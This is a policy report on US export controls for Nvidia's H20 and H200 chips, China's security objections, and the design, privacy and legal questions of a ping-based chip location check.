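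Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, called the summons normal international practice in CTILS's *Experts* (2025). *Experts* also warned that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. That warning is probably right, and is one of the better reasons to believe Nvidia's denial.

### What happened to sales

Beijing effectively halted H20 sales around August 2025, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), and Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. The CAC does not appear to have published any finding about the chip.

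The H200 met similar resistance. In January 2026, as Washington cleared the chip for export, Chinese customs told shipping agents that it could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each. Officials gave no reason. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists three suggested by observers, which are support for Chinese chipmakers, security and leverage in trade talks.

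Two weeks later Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Almost none were delivered until August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Press accounts differ on where those chips went. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, writes that small batches entered the mainland, while The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong. A ping-based check could hardly tell the two locations apart, because Hong Kong borders Shenzhen. US export rules treat Hong Kong and the mainland alike.

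By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H20 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, under 5% of what Chinese companies had ordered. Kress did not explain the decision. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* notes that the United States still allowed sales of both chips to vetted Chinese firms, so American licensing was no longer keeping the H20 out.

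It is hard to tell how much the security complaint mattered. If the CAC believed that Nvidia's chips leaked data, ByteDance and Tencent would be odd companies to supply first, since they hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people. A fear of remote shutdown fits the pattern better, because a country can tolerate a few tens of thousands of chips that a rival might disable, but relying on two million would be a serious dependence. Industrial policy explains the pattern at least as well, without requiring any belief about backdoors.

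### Place, data and shutdown

The dispute runs together three functions that need different things from a chip.

| | Reporting a place | Reading a customer's data | Switching a chip off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | A secret key and a routine for signing a number | A path from its memory to an outsider | A command it obeys, or an expiry date it enforces |
| What the outsider gets | A maximum distance | Models, code or files | Control over whether it runs |
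| Does it work offline? | No | No | A command does not; an expiry date does |
| Worst result of an attack | False locations, or a map of someone's chips | Theft | Halted work, possibly for ransom |

The ping-based check needs only the first of these functions. A landmark server times the chip's signed reply to estimate the chip's maximum distance from the server. The server doesn't request any data from the chip's memory, and the chip keeps running if it fails the check.

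The CAC still had some reason to worry that location checks could lead to remote shutdown. Location checks and licences that a chip needs in order to run both depend on a secure key in the chip, so building the first makes the second easier to add. Knowing where chips are also makes a shutdown more useful to whoever can order one. Congress has so far kept location checks separate from shutdown functions, although the June 2026 text of the Act does not rule out a kill switch.

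AI servers can also be tracked without any function in the chip. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had hidden location devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to be diverted. H200s bound for China have to pass through the United States for third-party testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A suspicious Chinese buyer might well see that stop as a chance for someone to tamper with them. Nvidia's assurances about its own designs cannot address that worry, although opening the servers on arrival to inspect them would partly address it.

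### The least data a location check needs

A verifier can run the ping-based check on three facts about each reply:

- the chip's identity, which can be a code number
- the landmark that asked, whose position the verifier already knows
- the time the reply took.

The verifier can delete the random number and the signature once it has checked them, or keep them in case of a dispute. It also needs the date to spot chips that have stopped replying. The landmark has to see the internet address the reply comes from, but doesn't have to store that address.

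The record would fit in about 150 bytes, most of it the signature. Weekly checks on a million GPUs would produce less than 8 gigabytes a year, with 52 entries per chip. By default, Fleet Intelligence sends about 525,600 health readings a year from each machine, in addition to the inventory. Those readings help an operator keep its GPUs working, but the export rules don't depend on a chip's temperature.

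The verifier can further limit what each organisation sees by splitting the data. One organisation could run the landmarks and see only code numbers, while another held the list linking codes to owners and looked up an owner only when a chip failed the check. For chips that passed, BIS would receive a country-level answer, such as "not in China". The method's imprecision also helps protect privacy, because a reply time does not show which building a GPU is in.

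Anyone who can tell which codes belong to one company can use even this small record to count its GPUs in a region, and a run of missing replies may show that the company has closed a site. Changing the codes every year would limit such inferences, but the verifier would lose some of the history it uses to detect that a chip has moved.

### Whether a signed reply makes a chip easier to attack

Reber mainly argues that a control built into every chip creates a single point of failure, because hackers who find a flaw in it can use that flaw everywhere. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping copies of the keys for its own use. Fifteen specialists, including Ronald Rivest, Whitfield Diffie and Bruce Schneier, made a similar argument in 2015. *Keys Under Doormats* warned that giving governments access to encrypted data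 would make systems more complex and concentrate valuable secrets where attackers could look for them.

Both examples concern access to data. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a Clipper user could forge the field that identified the key and then encrypt messages that the government couldn't read. His attack blocked the government's access without exposing honest users, and a smuggler might defeat a location check in a similar way. The danger to honest users came from the store of keys. A location check has no such store, because each private key stays in its chip and cannot decrypt the owner's files.

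The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites unnamed software experts as confirming that location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security. The design of the exchange supports their claim. The chip needs to accept only a random number of fixed length and can reject any other message. The chip's server can open the connection, so the owner need not let outsiders in through the firewall. Someone who took over a landmark could send more random numbers or lie about the timing, but the chip would not accept commands from them.

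A location routine would add little risk, but it could still have bugs. DCGM Exporter, which also only reads information, exposed GPU identifiers and had a flaw that let strangers crash it. The location routine should use its key only for location checks, or an attacker might disguise some other message as a random number and get the chip to sign it. It should also limit how often it answers, so that nobody can keep the security processor busy with requests.

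The update that installs the feature is a more serious risk. Most existing GPUs would need new firmware to take part, and a company that can sign firmware could in principle add a shutdown command too. Nvidia already has that power over its chips, even without a location check. Outsiders cannot verify all of the firmware, so the CAC could not confirm Nvidia's denial by reading code, and Nvidia would struggle to prove it. Owners can partly protect themselves by blocking every outside connection except those to published landmarks. A firewall would not stop an expiry date built into the chip, so Reber's objections are much stronger against licences to run than against pings.

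### Trade secrets and contracts

Many customers would worry more about Nvidia than about hackers, because the number, location and load of a company's GPUs can reveal its plans. When Meta was training Llama 3, for instance, a rival with only the load readings could have added up the GPU-hours, roughly estimated the model's size, and guessed when it would be ready.

Nvidia competes with the neoclouds it supplies, because it rents out GPUs through its own DGX Cloud business. A supplier that can see a customer's GPUs running at full load knows that the customer needs more, which helps the supplier negotiate a price. A neocloud's contracts may also forbid it to reveal who its renters are or what they use.

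Pings mostly avoid revealing how busy a GPU is, because it replies to a landmark whether it is busy or idle. Fleet size is harder to keep private. An auditor could give Nvidia or BIS only a total, such as 9,000 of 10,000 GPUs confirmed outside China, and ask the owner for serial numbers only for the other 1,000. Nvidia could also promise by contract to keep compliance records away from its sales and cloud staff, and let outsiders audit that promise. An independent landmark operator would be better, because Nvidia would not have the records.

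Nvidia could also use contracts to get customers' consent to location checks and to sharing the results with BIS. It has been asking neocloud customers to guarantee that they will not install its chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely, according to a CNBC report summarised in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A consent clause would bind only the company that signs it, so each seller along the chain would have to include it in the next sale.

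### People in the files

Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. The serial number and reply time of a GPU in a company's data centre are not normally personal data, but know-your-customer files do contain personal data, including the names of directors and owners and sometimes copies of their passports.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one set by EU law or the law of a member state. BIS requirements don't qualify, so a cloud company in Frankfurt cannot use them as grounds for sending its renters' ownership details to an American seller. It would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. Transferring the details to the United States also needs its own legal basis. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia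 Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's new requirement raises practical questions for European providers, and that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits.

The provider can avoid much of this by sending conclusions instead of documents, and that might satisfy BIS's remote-access rule. A screening firm in Europe could examine the ownership papers and report that none of the 40 renters has a parent in a restricted country. The firm would give names to the seller or BIS only when it found a problem. The seller would have to trust the firm, since a "friendly" one would be as useless here as at a warehouse.

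### Chinese data law

The CAC based its summons on China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, according to MLex's *China's Internet regulator summons Nvidia amid security concerns over H20 chips* (2025). It also relied on the law protecting personal information, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). These laws restrict what data companies can send abroad. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS would very likely count as a law-enforcement body because it investigates and punishes export violations.

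China's limits on giving foreign authorities data stored in China hardly affect location checks on GPUs in Malaysia or Singapore, since neither the chips nor the landmarks are in China. But they matter a great deal for H200s sold under licence to Chinese companies, which have to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If BIS asked Tencent who had rented its H200s, Tencent might need Beijing's permission to answer. Giving BIS only a summary would help little, because a summary drawn from records in China is also data stored there.

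Chinese law also affects checks outside China. If a Malaysian data centre asks a Singaporean renter about its Shanghai parent, the parent may refuse to answer, citing Chinese law. Even an honest refusal is a red flag for the seller, and the renter will probably lose its GPUs. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after BIS published the remote-access rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A ban on answering such questions would be an obvious option.

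China and the United States have settled a similar conflict before. For years China prevented American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges. The two countries reached an agreement in 2022, and American inspectors examined the audit files in Hong Kong. Chinese companies badly wanted to keep their listings, but Beijing has been holding back H200s itself, so threatening to cut off the chips would give Washington much less leverage.

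### When BIS can have the records

American exporters must keep records of controlled sales for five years and produce them when BIS asks. In 2025, BIS requested records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. It can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents. A customer's confidentiality agreement would rarely prevent such a disclosure, because these agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

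Readings from a running GPU are less clearly records of its sale, so BIS might need a subpoena to get them. Even then, it could get only data that still exists, and Fleet Intelligence keeps data for a year by default. But if Nvidia uses a location report to approve a customer's next order, the report arguably becomes part of the record of that sale, and Nvidia would have to keep it for five years. Minimising data therefore works best if the compliance file contains only the result of a check.

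Nvidia can also volunteer information. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. No general rule stops an American vendor from giving BIS its own business records, though doing so may breach a contract or a foreign data law. Cloud providers have less freedom because the US Stored Communications Act restricts companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government their subscribers' records, unless the subscriber consents or another exception applies. Consent clauses in rental contracts would solve this for new customers.

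Customers abroad may be uneasy if an American company can be forced to hand over records of where their computing takes place. Nvidia would hold less of this data if a third party ran the landmark servers, but a third party in the United States could also be subpoenaed. One in Singapore or Switzerland would be harder for BIS to reach, and BIS would have less reason to trust it. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to report only failed checks and delete passing results after a few months, so that a later legal demand would yield little about honest owners.

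### Sites that cannot connect

Some legitimate owners have chips that cannot answer a ping. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies in allied countries keep secret work on networks with no outside connection, and some power companies and laboratories isolate their systems for safety. A rule that treated a missing reply as diversion would wrongly flag all of these owners.

Sending a chip to an embassy for inspection may not work either, because many secret facilities destroy hardware that has handled classified data instead of letting it leave. Even a successful location ping would reveal to an outsider that a military site has GPUs, how many it has, and roughly when it gets more.

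For government sites, the natural substitute is an agreement between governments. The United States already monitors arms it has sold abroad this way. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, for example, embassy staff check that the buyer still has the equipment and uses it as agreed. For GPUs, a cleared inspector could watch staff enter a random number on the isolated system and take away only the signed replies. The inspector would learn that certain chips were running in that room on that day, but nothing about the work they were doing. The site would not have to connect a foreign device to its network.

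An exemption for isolated sites would attract smugglers if any buyer could claim it. Commerce could limit the exemption to named public bodies whose government confirms the claim, and require inspections for private companies. A neocloud could not plausibly claim the exemption, because its customers have to connect to the GPUs they rent.
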